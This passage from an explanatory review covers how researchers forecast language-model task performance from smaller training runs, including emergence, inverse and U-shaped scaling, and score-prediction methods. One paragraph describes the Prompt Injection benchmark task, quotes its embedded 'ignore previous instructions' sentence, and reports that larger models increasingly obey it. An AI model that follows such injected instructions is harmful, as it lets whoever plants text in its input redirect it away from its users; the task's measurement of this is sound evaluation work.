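Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They rescored three BIG-bench tasks with metrics that give partial credit, including BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, and the sharp rises remained. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that some partial-credit metrics can also change abruptly. BLEU counts the sequences of one, two, three and four words that an answer shares with a reference answer, then takes the geometric mean of the four results. A perfect three-word answer can score zero because it contains no four-word sequence. In their simulations, ROUGE-L-Sum,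 which also measures overlap, drops sharply when the error rate per token rises slightly. The sharp rises in BLEURT scores are harder to explain this way, because BLEURT uses a trained model to rate answers instead of just counting matching words.

Schaeffer and colleagues say that some reported cases of emergence came from the choice of metric, but they explicitly do not claim that language models can't have emergent abilities. Later researchers found tasks on which performance still seems to improve suddenly under smooth metrics.

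### From log probability to a multiple-choice answer

The ten-token calculation doesn't explain multiple-choice tests, where the model may need to produce only a single letter, or nothing at all. The evaluator often just compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, which the ICML conference published in 2025, broke the scoring of one question into steps:

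1. The evaluator takes the log probability that the model assigns to the correct option. The negative of this number is the loss on that option.
2. Exponentiating gives the option's probability among everything the model could have written next.
3. Dividing by the total probability of all the listed options gives the correct option's share.
4. The model gets the question right if the correct option has the largest share.

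The first two steps concern only the correct option, so a forecast of its loss is enough to calculate its probability. The third and fourth also depend on the wrong options. Suppose a question has four options and two models assign these probabilities:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct option | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Most tempting wrong option | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Each of the other two options | 0.005 | 0.005 |
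| Loss on the correct option | 3.91 nats | 3.22 nats |
| Correct option's share | 50% | 40% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Result | Right | Wrong |

The larger model gives the correct option twice the probability that the smaller model did, so its loss on that option falls by 0.69 nats. But it also gives the tempting wrong option five times the probability, so it now gets the question wrong.

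As a model learns, a correct answer can easily become more probable while the probability of a wrong answer rises faster. A weak model asked for the capital of Australia may spread its probability over irrelevant text. As it learns that the name of an Australian city should come next, Canberra and Sydney both become more probable, and for a while Sydney may gain faster. Schaeffer and colleagues found that correct and incorrect options usually gain probability together as compute increases, but for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the incorrect ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

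If the correct option's share is above 50%, the model's answer must be right, and if it is below 25% on a question with four options, the answer must be wrong. Between those values, the result depends on how the wrong options divide the rest. In the example, the larger model gives the three wrong options a total probability of 0.06. If each had received 0.02, the correct option would have won with the same 40% share. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore argue that predicting accuracy requires a forecast of the probability on wrong options for each question, not just the average.

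### How much of the relation with compute survives

To measure the effect, Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of open models, none with more than 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. Some comparisons used models of different sizes, and others used saved copies of one model from different points in its training. For each question, the researchers calculated the correlation between the models' training compute and their scores. A correlation of 1 means more compute always went with a better score, and 0 means no relation.

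On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log probability of the correct option. The proportion fell to about 40% when the score was the correct option's share, and it was lower still when the score was accuracy.

The relation therefore weakens mostly before anyone marks an answer right or wrong. Switching from the share to the Brier score made little difference and did not restore the relation that had existed for log probability. This is compatible with the earlier LaMDA result, because the Brier score removes the abrupt change that occurs when one option overtakes another, so the average over a whole test can improve smoothly. But the Brier score still depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, and in the example above it gets worse even though the loss on the correct option improves.

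The same ordering of metrics seen on ARC-Challenge appeared in at least 82% of comparisons across benchmarks and model families, whichever of three standard correlation measures the researchers used.

The final drop, from share to accuracy, is partly due to tied scores. Suppose eight models are ranked by compute and only the largest gets a question right. No model did worse than a smaller one, yet the rank correlation between compute and accuracy is only 0.58, because seven of the eight scores are tied at zero. A low correlation under accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models behaved erratically. This problem doesn't apply to the earlier and larger drop from 90% to 40%, since the correct option's share can take any value between 0 and 100%.

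The study also measured correlations in existing models and did not test forecasts of new ones. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that researchers might fit a separate scaling law to each answer option in every question, including the wrong options, but they don't know whether such laws would extrapolate accurately.

### Measuring success rates close to zero

When a model writes out its answer, a flat score may just mean that the test is too coarse to detect small improvements. On a test of 100 questions with one attempt at each, the lowest score above zero is 1%, so a rise in the model's success rate from 0.01% to 0.1% will probably go unnoticed.

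Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* with a method called PassUntil. It samples answers to a problem until a set number have passed, then divides the number of passes by the number of attempts. If the target is one pass and it comes on the 20,000th attempt, the estimated pass rate is 0.005%. To limit computation, they stopped after 100,000 attempts on most tasks and 10,000 on HumanEval.

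They found steady improvement where ordinary tests show only zeros. On one hard HumanEval problem, their three smallest models never succeeded. The next three, with 0.5, 0.9 and 1.5 billion parameters, passed 0.06%, 0.19% and 0.81% of the time. On an easier problem, the pass rate rose from 0.4% to 80% across the same six models.

Because an average would mostly reflect the easier problems, Hu and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each problem as well as one curve to each whole test. They trained two series of models, one on code and the other on a mixture of code and general text, and used the six smaller models in each to predict the pass rate of a seventh with 2.4 billion parameters. Besides HumanEval, the tests were questions about dates and a task in which the model names a film from a row of emoji:

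| Test (training data) | Actual pass rate | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from separate curves | Error of the separate curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval (code and text) | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% | 2.9% |
| Date questions (code and text) | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% | 1.7% |
| Films from emoji (code and text) | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% | 19% |

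The errors are percentages of the actual pass rate. Hu and colleagues emphasise the 0.05% error, but it is the best of four results and surely owes something to luck. The separate curves did better than the single curve on three tests and worse on the fourth. The forecasts were also short-range, because the 2.4-billion-parameter model used only about 2.5 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit, compared with at least 1,000 times for OpenAI's HumanEval forecast. The experiment shows that very low pass rates contain useful information, but it doesn't show that they support a long extrapolation.

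To save computation, Hu and colleagues stop sampling after as few as one or two passes, which can make the estimated pass rate too high. If sampling stops at the first success and the true pass rate is 0.1%, the estimate will average about 0.7%, because a lucky early success gives a very high estimate. The bias is proportionally larger at lower pass rates, so it would tend to flatten the fitted curve, as dropping unsolved problems could have done in OpenAI's forecast.

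Lucky guesses are a problem at this level of detail too. Some film titles are common words, such as "It", which even a small model will sometimes produce by chance. Hu and colleagues removed nine of the 50 emoji problems for this reason.

Repeated sampling is practical only for tasks on which random guessing almost never succeeds, which rules out multiple-choice tests. If a model's true success rate on a suitable task is 0.1%, 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, which is enough to show that the rate isn't zero. On a four-option test, distinguishing a true rate of 25.1% from the 25% expected by chance would take about 750,000 independent answers.

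### Turning a smooth measure back into a result

A smooth metric can make gradual progress visible, but users usually care about results that have a threshold. A program with one missing bracket is very close to correct by edit distance, but it doesn't run. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account. Hu and colleagues object to substitute metrics because a smooth curve for another quantity doesn't explain or predict the sudden rise in the score people care about. Schaeffer and colleagues accepted in 2023 that the best metric depends on what people want, and said they knew of no research on whether human judgements of quality have thresholds.

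I would still use smooth metrics, since a forecaster can predict one and convert the prediction into the test score.

A forecaster can in principle convert a predicted per-token accuracy into an exact-match score, but the conversion magnifies errors. If the forecaster predicts 95% accuracy per token and the model achieves 93%, the predicted score on ten-token answers is 60% and the actual score is 48%. Longer answers require more precise predictions. For a 200-token program, per-token accuracies of 99%, 99.5% and 99.9% give pass rates of 13%, 37% and 82%, so the forecaster would need to predict the per-token error rate to within a few tenths of a percentage point.

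Many different programs can solve the same coding problem, so the probability of one reference solution is only part of the probability of passing. Hu and colleagues therefore measure pass rates by running the programs instead of calculating them from the loss.

They do use the loss for problems so hard that the small models rarely or never solve them. On easier problems, where they can measure both the loss on a reference solution and the pass rate, they estimate how the two are related. They then forecast the larger model's loss on each hard problem and use that relation to convert it to a pass rate. This method covers problems that OpenAI's method would have excluded, but it assumes that hard problems follow the same relation as easy ones. If the small models never solve the hard problems, their results can't confirm that assumption.

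## Do some abilities still appear suddenly, or get worse, when the metric is smooth?

A hard problem may need a skill that small models haven't begun to learn, in which case even a finer metric would give a forecaster no progress to detect. Smoothly falling pretraining loss doesn't rule this out, because the loss is an average and can fall smoothly while parts of it drop suddenly.

Suppose a model needs some skill to predict one token in every 100,000, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 3 nats to 0.1. The average loss over all tokens falls by 2.9 / 100,000, or about 0.00003 nats. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss varies with the random seed by about 0.02 nats, nearly 700 times as much, so nobody watching the average would notice that the model had learned the skill.

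### A smooth curve made of small jumps

The whole loss curve may consist of such changes, according to Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. In their model, predicting text takes a long list of separate skills and facts, and a network has either learned each one or not. Networks learn the most frequently useful skills first, because those reduce the loss most. The frequencies follow a power law, so the share of predictions that need the kth skill is proportional to k^−(α+1). If every skill lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it applies, a network that has learned the first n skills has a loss of

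L = a + B · n^(−α)

where a is the loss after learning everything and B is a constant. The second term is the loss on predictions that need a skill the network still lacks. With α = 0.4, doubling the number of skills always multiplies that term by 0.76, although each skill arrived all at once.

If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, so the loss also falls as a power law in model size. For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a network must train on a fixed number of examples of a skill to learn it, so a skill that is ten times rarer takes ten times as much text to learn.

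"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tested whether many sudden improvements can average out to a smooth loss curve, using an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a network received 100 random bits and had to report whether the number of ones in three particular positions was odd or even. Looking at only two of the three positions is no better than guessing, so a partial solution doesn't lower the loss. As the networks grew, the average loss followed a power law, while the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for more frequent subtasks. This shows that sudden changes can add up to a smooth law, but not that language works the same way, because the researchers built the dataset to have this structure.

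For language, Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models, and recorded the loss on about 10 million individual tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped abruptly at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They suggest this is because most tokens depend on many skills at once. That may be right, but it makes their theory hard to refute, since any gradual curve could be a sum of small jumps. They acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They had only one run at each size, so some of the abrupt drops may be noise.

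The other evidence for the theory comes from grouping tokens by how the loss on each one depends on the network's parameters. Some groups matched recognisable skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The theory predicted that group sizes would fall off with a slope of −1.08, and the measured slope was −1.24. The uncertainty is at least 0.2, so the measurement is consistent with the theory but would also be consistent with many other theories.

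If the theory holds, a forecaster could estimate when a model will learn a skill from how often the skill helps predict the training text and how learning time depends on that frequency. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) keeps the premise of discrete skills but compares two assumptions about timing. If learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, the frequencies in the artificial dataset imply that loss falls in proportion to the number of training steps raised to the power −0.29. If networks learn skills one after another at a steady rate, the exponent is −0.40.

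Frequency may not determine the order in which models learn skills either. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues in which language models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them, so a rare skill could appear late because it depends on others. The same paper reports that Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden. This is closer to direct evidence than the Pythia results.

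### A threshold in the loss

Some test scores don't improve at all until pretraining loss is low enough. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They tested saved copies of each model at intervals of about 43 billion tokens, on six tasks in each language:

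| Pattern | English tasks | Chinese tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Score improves from the start | TriviaQA, HellaSwag, RACE, WinoGrande | NLPCC-KBQA, ClozeT, CLUEWSC, C3 |
| Score stays near chance until the loss reaches about 2.2 | MMLU, GSM8K | C-Eval, GSM8K-Chinese |

The tasks that improved from the start covered trivia, common sense, reading comprehension and working out what a pronoun refers to. The four that improved only later covered exam questions and school mathematics, and they all began to improve at about the same loss, whatever the size of the model.

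Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models of up to 6 billion parameters on up to 500 billion tokens each, so none took more than about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP to train. All of them stayed close to chance on the four late tasks. A forecaster with only these models would have seen useful trends on the other eight tasks but not on these four.

Changing the metric did not remove the threshold. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability of the correct answer also stayed flat until the loss reached about 2.2. The Brier score improved a little earlier, but it was no better than 0.75 before the threshold. A model can get 0.75 by always giving each of the four options a probability of 25%, so the early improvement didn't require knowledge of the answers.

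These results count against the view that emergence is always an artefact of metrics, but Du and colleagues did not try continuous metrics on the two mathematics tasks. They also didn't report the log probability of the correct answer, which is more sensitive to progress when that probability is near zero.

Alternatively, the models may have had to learn how to answer multiple-choice questions before they could show what they knew. This is less likely to be the full explanation, because RACE uses a similar format and its scores improved from the start. Du and colleagues think MMLU scores start improving late because the questions are harder.

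The 2.2 threshold applies only to Du's training text and tokenizer, and there is no reason to expect all abilities to share a threshold. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found that one ability appeared at a loss of around 0.065 and another at a little over 0.1, though these losses can't be compared with Du's. Larger models gained each ability after fewer training examples, but at nearly the same loss as smaller models, except for the smallest model in one experiment. A threshold measured in one model may therefore apply to others trained with the same recipe, although someone must first train a model past the threshold to find it.

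### When identical recipes give different results

Researchers usually train one model at each size because large runs are expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025, revised 2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 200 small networks at each size, varying only the random seed. They trained each network to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested it on 40-digit numbers.

At many sizes the networks split into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that couldn't, with few in between. The share of successful networks rose gradually with size, but the most common score jumped from low to high at the size where the successful group became the larger one.

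Variation between training runs could mislead a forecaster. Suppose successful runs score 80%, failed runs score zero, and the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. The average scores over many runs are then 8%, 24%, 48% and 72%. A researcher who trains one model at each size will most likely see 0, 0, 80% and 80%, and may conclude that the ability needs a model of the third size. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, some seeds produced a sudden jump across sizes and others produced an almost straight line.

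The networks still formed two groups when the researchers measured the highest loss on any token of the answer, which changes continuously, so exact-match scoring did not cause the split. The networks also needed a minimum size to succeed. One-layer networks added numbers of the training lengths perfectly but never managed the longer sums, however wide the researchers made them. The first successes came at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

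Zhao and colleagues then looked for the same effect in language models. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the final layers with random values and continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 random restarts for each mixture. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, the smaller model's restarts split into a group scoring near zero, which had not learned to give a valid answer, and a group scoring at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The larger model's restarts all scored around 25% or better. The smaller model's loss on MMLU answers also split into two groups, but its loss on the training text was distributed smoothly around a single peak, so a forecaster could not have told from the training loss which restarts had failed.

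Increasing model size can also make the worst result worse. In a third experiment, networks learned to turn statements into questions, using either the English rule or a simpler rule based on word order. On sentences where the two rules give different answers, networks with three layers typically scored around 70%. Most networks with six layers scored 100%, but some scored zero because they had learned the word-order rule.

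A forecast for one large run should therefore include both the probability that it learns the ability and the score it will get if it does. Repeated small runs could help estimate that probability. If one run in ten succeeds at some size, a single run will probably fail, but 20 runs have an 88% chance of producing at least one success. It is unclear how much this matters for the largest models, because the addition networks were tiny and the Qwen restarts began from finished models instead of repeating all of pretraining.

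### Using fine-tuning as an early warning

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to forecast abilities for which every small model scores near chance. They found that fine-tuning a model on examples of a task allows it to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss than it would need with only a few examples in the prompt. More examples move the starting point further. The method uses this pattern in four steps:

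1. Take saved copies of a small model from different points in its training, each with a known pretraining loss.
2. Fine-tune each copy on different amounts of data from the task.
3. For each amount of data, estimate the loss at which the score starts to rise.
4. Extrapolate to the few examples that fit in a prompt.

For the last step they fitted the formula

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, E is the loss at which the score starts to rise, and k, α and C are constants.

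They fitted the formula to copies of a 3-billion-parameter model called OpenLLaMA and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They left out the later copies to measure how early the method would have worked. On MMLU, the first model to beat chance used 4.3 times as much compute as the models the method needed to succeed. The ratio was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

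These forecasts reach only a short way ahead, and the standard for success was fairly generous. Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as correct if it came within 0.1 nats of the loss at which the ability actually began to appear. Under Kaplan and colleagues' law, reducing the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 takes about 2.8 times the compute, so the permitted error is a large part of the distance forecast. But when the fit included all the 3-billion-parameter copies, the errors were well below the limit on every task.

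Snell and colleagues note that this falls far short of OpenAI's HumanEval forecast, though OpenAI had an easier task because it started with problems that its small models sometimes solved. Predicting the start of an ability a factor of four ahead is a modest result, but most methods can't predict it at all.

The researchers also made a forecast about APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters solved between 0.04% and 0.16% of its problems. The researchers predicted that real progress would start at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this forecast, and it assumes that Meta would have kept the same training data, which reportedly wasn't optimised for code.

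### Late learning or weak measurement?

An ability may appear late because small models lack it, or because they have part of it that the test fails to detect. The difference matters to forecasters because better measurement would solve only the second problem.

The main evidence that weak measurement makes abilities seem to appear suddenly is the hidden progress that researchers found in the LaMDA models' loss on correct answers and in Hu and colleagues' repeated sampling. Snell and colleagues' results also support this explanation, since fine-tuning on a few hundred examples often lifted a model above chance. A model probably didn't learn school mathematics from scratch from so few problems. It more likely learned to use something it already had, though Snell and colleagues say they don't know whether fine-tuning reveals an existing ability or speeds up the learning of a new one.

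The strongest evidence for late learning is that some flat performance curves stay flat when the metric is changed. Du and colleagues found this on MMLU and C-Eval, and Snell and colleagues found it on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. Zhao and colleagues' one-layer networks are an even clearer case, because they could not add longer numbers however wide they were made.

Both explanations can be true of the same model. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks that gradually develop useful internal features while performing poorly, then suddenly master the whole task. No measure of their answers would show this gradual learning, so a forecaster would have to examine the network's internals and know what to look for.

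Researchers have to decide this separately for each task. When a score is flat, late learning is the better explanation if the log probability of correct answers is also flat, thousands of samples contain no successes, several seeds give the same result, and light fine-tuning makes no difference. Few published cases of emergence have passed all four checks.

### Scores that get worse

On some tasks, scores fall as models grow. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the results of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that received 99 entries and gave prizes to 11. One of the tasks it produced was Hindsight Neglect, on which larger models did worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. The organisers tested entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, trained with about 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP.

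One winning task, NeQA, tests whether models handle the word "not" correctly. It consists of ordinary multiple-choice questions with "not" inserted after "is", which reverses the correct answer. One question asks what a beagle is not a type of, with the choices "dog" and "pigeon". Human checkers agreed with the official answers 98% of the time. Small models score about 50%, as if guessing. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP of training compute, many model families do worse than guessing because they choose answers like "dog", which would be correct without the "not".

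McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to an easier task contained in the intended one. A small model can't handle the question format at all. A larger one can, and it has learned that beagles are dogs, but it fails to apply the negation, so that fact leads it to the wrong answer.

Accuracy can fall while every underlying skill improves. As an invented example, suppose models answer two-choice questions that contain a negation. A model that can't handle the question format picks at random, and one that can is correct only if it also handles the negation. A small model that never handles the format scores 50%. A medium model handles the format 80% of the time, and the negation in 20% of those cases, so it scores 26%. A large model that always handles the format, and handles the negation 90% of the time, scores 90%. Someone who had tested only the small and medium models would expect the large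 one to do even worse.

Larger models also did worse on the winning tasks for other reasons. Some prompts ask for an unusual ending to a famous saying, and larger models are more likely to give the version they have memorised. Others include correct but misleading examples, or may lead the model to copy a common human mistake.

Similar problems occur when models work with code. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 2021 study of Codex, an OpenAI model trained on Python, in which some prompts contained subtle bugs. Larger models still wrote correct programs more often than smaller ones, but the gap between results on buggy and clean prompts grew with model size. In a 2023 study by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the prompt swapped the meanings of two built-in Python functions, and larger models performed worse than smaller ones on the changed code.

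Performance can get worse with scale even when the metric is smooth. In the Prompt Injection task, a model must repeat or capitalise sentences without obeying any instructions inside them. One sentence is an instruction to ignore previous instructions and list the Seven Dwarves, and the correct response begins by copying the word "Ignore". The task's metric is the loss on the correct continuation. This loss fell until about 10^21 FLOP, as models learned to copy, and then rose in every model family, as models became more likely to follow the inserted instruction.

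### Curves that turn upward again

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 winning tasks on PaLM models. The largest, with 540 billion parameters, used about five times as much training compute as any model in the original contest. Six tasks now had U-shaped curves, where performance fell and then recovered. Four still got worse, and one improved throughout. The table shows accuracy on six of the tasks:

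| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% | U-shaped |
| NeQA | 43.7% | 46.3% | 29.0% | 40.0% | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap (altered sayings) | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% | U-shaped |
| Modus Tollens (a logical inference) | 100.0% | 0.0% | 57.7% | 76.0% | U-shaped |
| Redefine (symbols with new meanings) | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% | Falling |
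| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0% | 39.9% | 44.6% | 90.6% | Rising |

Performance on tasks described as "U-shaped" recovers to very different degrees. On Hindsight Neglect, the largest model did far better than any other, but on four of the six U-shaped tasks it still did worse than the smallest model. The smallest model's score can also be misleading. The correct answer to every Modus Tollens question is "Yes", so a model that always answers "Yes" scores 100% without doing any logical reasoning.

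Adding one solved example to the prompt also made the curves for the four declining tasks U-shaped or flat. On NeQA, the largest model's accuracy rose from 40.0% to 52.7% with one example, and to 89.0% when the example included step-by-step reasoning. The model could therefore do this task better than its score under the original prompt suggested.

Wei and colleagues agree that a hidden easier task could explain the U-shape, but they call this speculative and did not test it. Performance doesn't always recover in later models. GPT-4 did well on several of the tasks but scored below every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap.

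### What data from before a turn can't reveal

A plain power law can't describe a curve that stays flat and then falls, or one that changes direction. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that can. It joins several power laws smoothly at points they call breaks. With one break it is

y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

In this equation, y is the error or other measure, x is compute (or model size, or data), and a is the limit that y approaches. The exponent c₀ sets the slope before the break, d is where the break occurs, c₁ is the change in slope, and f sets how gradual the change is. When x is much smaller than d, the last bracket is almost exactly 1 whatever c₁ is, so measurements taken well before the break contain almost no information about what happens after it.

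Suppose a coding test has an error rate of 100% at first, so that a = 0, b = 1 and c₀ = 0, and let f = 0.5. The table gives the success rate for two different changes in slope:

| Compute relative to the break | Success rate if c₁ = 0.3 | Success rate if c₁ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.0015% | 0.003% |
| 1/10 | 0.15% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 10% | 19% |
| 10 | 50% | 75% |
| 100 | 75% | 94% |

With a tenth of the compute at which the break occurs, a model answering 1,000 questions would get one or two right on the first curve and three on the second. This difference is too small to tell which curve is correct, although their forecasts for a model with 100 times as much compute differ by 25 points. A curve with no break would also fit the early results quite well. Very precise measurements, like Hu and colleagues' estimates of tiny pass rates, could narrow the range of plausible curves if the change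 is gradual. If the break is sharper (a smaller f), even those measurements would not detect it until compute was close to d.

Caballero and colleagues report that their formula extrapolated better than four simpler formulas on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks. In most of their tests, however, they fitted the formula to data that included the region around or next to a break. The results therefore show that the formula can extend a curve when a break is already visible, but not that it can predict a break when the data contain no sign of one.

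A forecaster who has seen only a flat line should therefore give a wide range of possible curves. According to *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025), most existing methods give only a single best estimate.

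## How are task scores predicted from small training runs?

Once small models score above chance, forecasters can extrapolate from their results to larger models. Two-step prediction forecasts the loss from the planned compute, then converts that loss into a test score. Direct prediction fits a curve to the scores themselves, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 on HumanEval. Some researchers use models that other people have released instead of training small models of their own.

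### From compute to loss to score

Gadre and colleagues gave two-step prediction a broad test. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text called C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. Their first step is a loss law based on compute and the number of training tokens per parameter. For the second, they noticed that a model's average error rate across a group of tests closely followed its loss, and they fitted

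Err(L) = ε − k · exp(−γL)

L is the loss on held-out text from C4, Err is the average share of wrong answers, and ε, k and γ are constants estimated from the data. When the loss is very high, the last term is close to zero and the error rate is close to ε. As the loss falls, the error rate drops further below ε, and each equal reduction in loss widens the gap by the same percentage. With γ = 1, for example, each reduction of 0.1 nats widens the gap by about 10.5%, so later reductions improve the score more than early ones of the same size.

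When ε and k are 1 and γ is 10, this formula reduces to the calculation for ten-token answers and gives the chance of getting at least one token wrong. Estimating the constants from data lets the formula also cover tests on which a guess sometimes earns a point.

Gadre and colleagues fitted the second step to six models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters. They then predicted the results of a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion training tokens. It took 20 times as much compute as the six models combined and about 24 times as much as the largest. The errors in the table are percentages of the actual error rate:

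| Training data | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.9% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% |

The forecasts were excellent for the average across tasks but poor for many single tasks. If a model gets 35% of the HellaSwag questions wrong, a forecast with a relative error of 82% would put that figure at about 6% or 64%.

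Averages are easier to predict because forecasts that are too high cancel out ones that are too low. On RedPajama, the errors for the four single tasks average 13%. If 17 tasks had independent errors of about that size, the error of their average would be around 3%. The 0.05% error is therefore probably partly luck. The 2.9% error on RefinedWeb is a better guide to the method's accuracy, as is the 3.6% error for a second target, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens.

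A good forecast of the average task score can help a developer choose between training recipes, but it doesn't show whether the model will write working code. The choice of tasks also made the forecast easier. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 tasks and kept only those on which at least one 154-million-parameter model scored ten points above chance. This filter excluded MMLU.

The second step also needs larger models than the first. When Gadre and colleagues left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the second step, the error on the RedPajama average rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. The largest remaining model had 411 million parameters, which raised the extrapolation ratio from about 24 to about 280. The loss forecast came within 0.7% without using the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The models for the score forecast used about 11 times as much compute as those for the loss forecast.

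The accuracy of a loss forecast also depends on the kind of text. Gadre and colleagues found that for models trained on C4, a dataset of filtered English web pages, forecasts of loss on code were often far off, but forecasts of loss on German text were reliable. It is therefore hard to guess which kinds of text will have inaccurate forecasts.

### Using the loss on the correct answer

A forecaster can bring the first step closer to the task by measuring loss only on the correct answers to the test questions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta did this for its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. The team fitted a line relating small models' training compute to their loss on the correct answers, then fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, relating that loss to accuracy.

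Meta added its older Llama 2 models to the second fit because they were trained with more compute than the small models and so covered more of the curve. Combining the two families assumes that a given loss on the correct answers corresponds to the same accuracy in both, even though Llama 2 had a different data mixture and tokenizer. Meta describes its method as accurate, but the public example covers only one test, ARC-Challenge.

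Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tried a similar method on eight multiple-choice tests. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with 20 to 200 training tokens per parameter. They used the ladder to predict the scores of two models from the open OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. The 7-billion model took about 80 times as much compute as the largest ladder model, and the 13-billion model about 200 times. The ladder as a whole took less than 1% of the two models' combined compute.

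The first step has the same form as Hoffmann and colleagues' law. It predicts the loss on the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes to reduce the influence of the tokenizer. The second step is the sigmoid

Acc(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

where L₀ is the loss at the middle of the S, k sets its steepness, and a and b set its upper and lower ends. Bhagia and colleagues fitted it to about 1,400 pairs of loss and accuracy from saved copies of the ladder models. They also added an artificial point with zero loss and 100% accuracy, so that the curve would behave sensibly where the small models had no data. The table gives the errors in percentage points:

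| Test | Number of questions | Error for the 7B model | Error for the 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 |
| Average | | 3.8 | 4.2 |

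These forecasts for single tasks are much better than those Gadre and colleagues made from general loss. But the largest errors were on ARC-Challenge, the test Meta had used, where the ladder's predictions were too low.

An error in the predicted loss changes predicted accuracy more when the sigmoid is steeper. At the sigmoid's steepest point, an error of 0.01 in the loss changes predicted accuracy by about 2.3 points on HellaSwag but only 0.5 points on CommonsenseQA. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the CommonsenseQA loss forecast was off by 11.7%, yet the final accuracy forecast was off by only 4.2%. On ARC-Challenge, the errors from the two steps compounded. The loss forecast was off by 7.0%, the sigmoid was off by 7.6% even when given the true loss, and the combined forecast was off by 16.9%.

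Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the task loss of one of the largest ladder models varied over its last ten saved copies. Tests with more variation tended to have larger errors in the sigmoid step, with a correlation of 0.82 for the 7-billion-parameter target. A forecaster can measure this variation before training the large model to see which predictions are likely to be less accurate.

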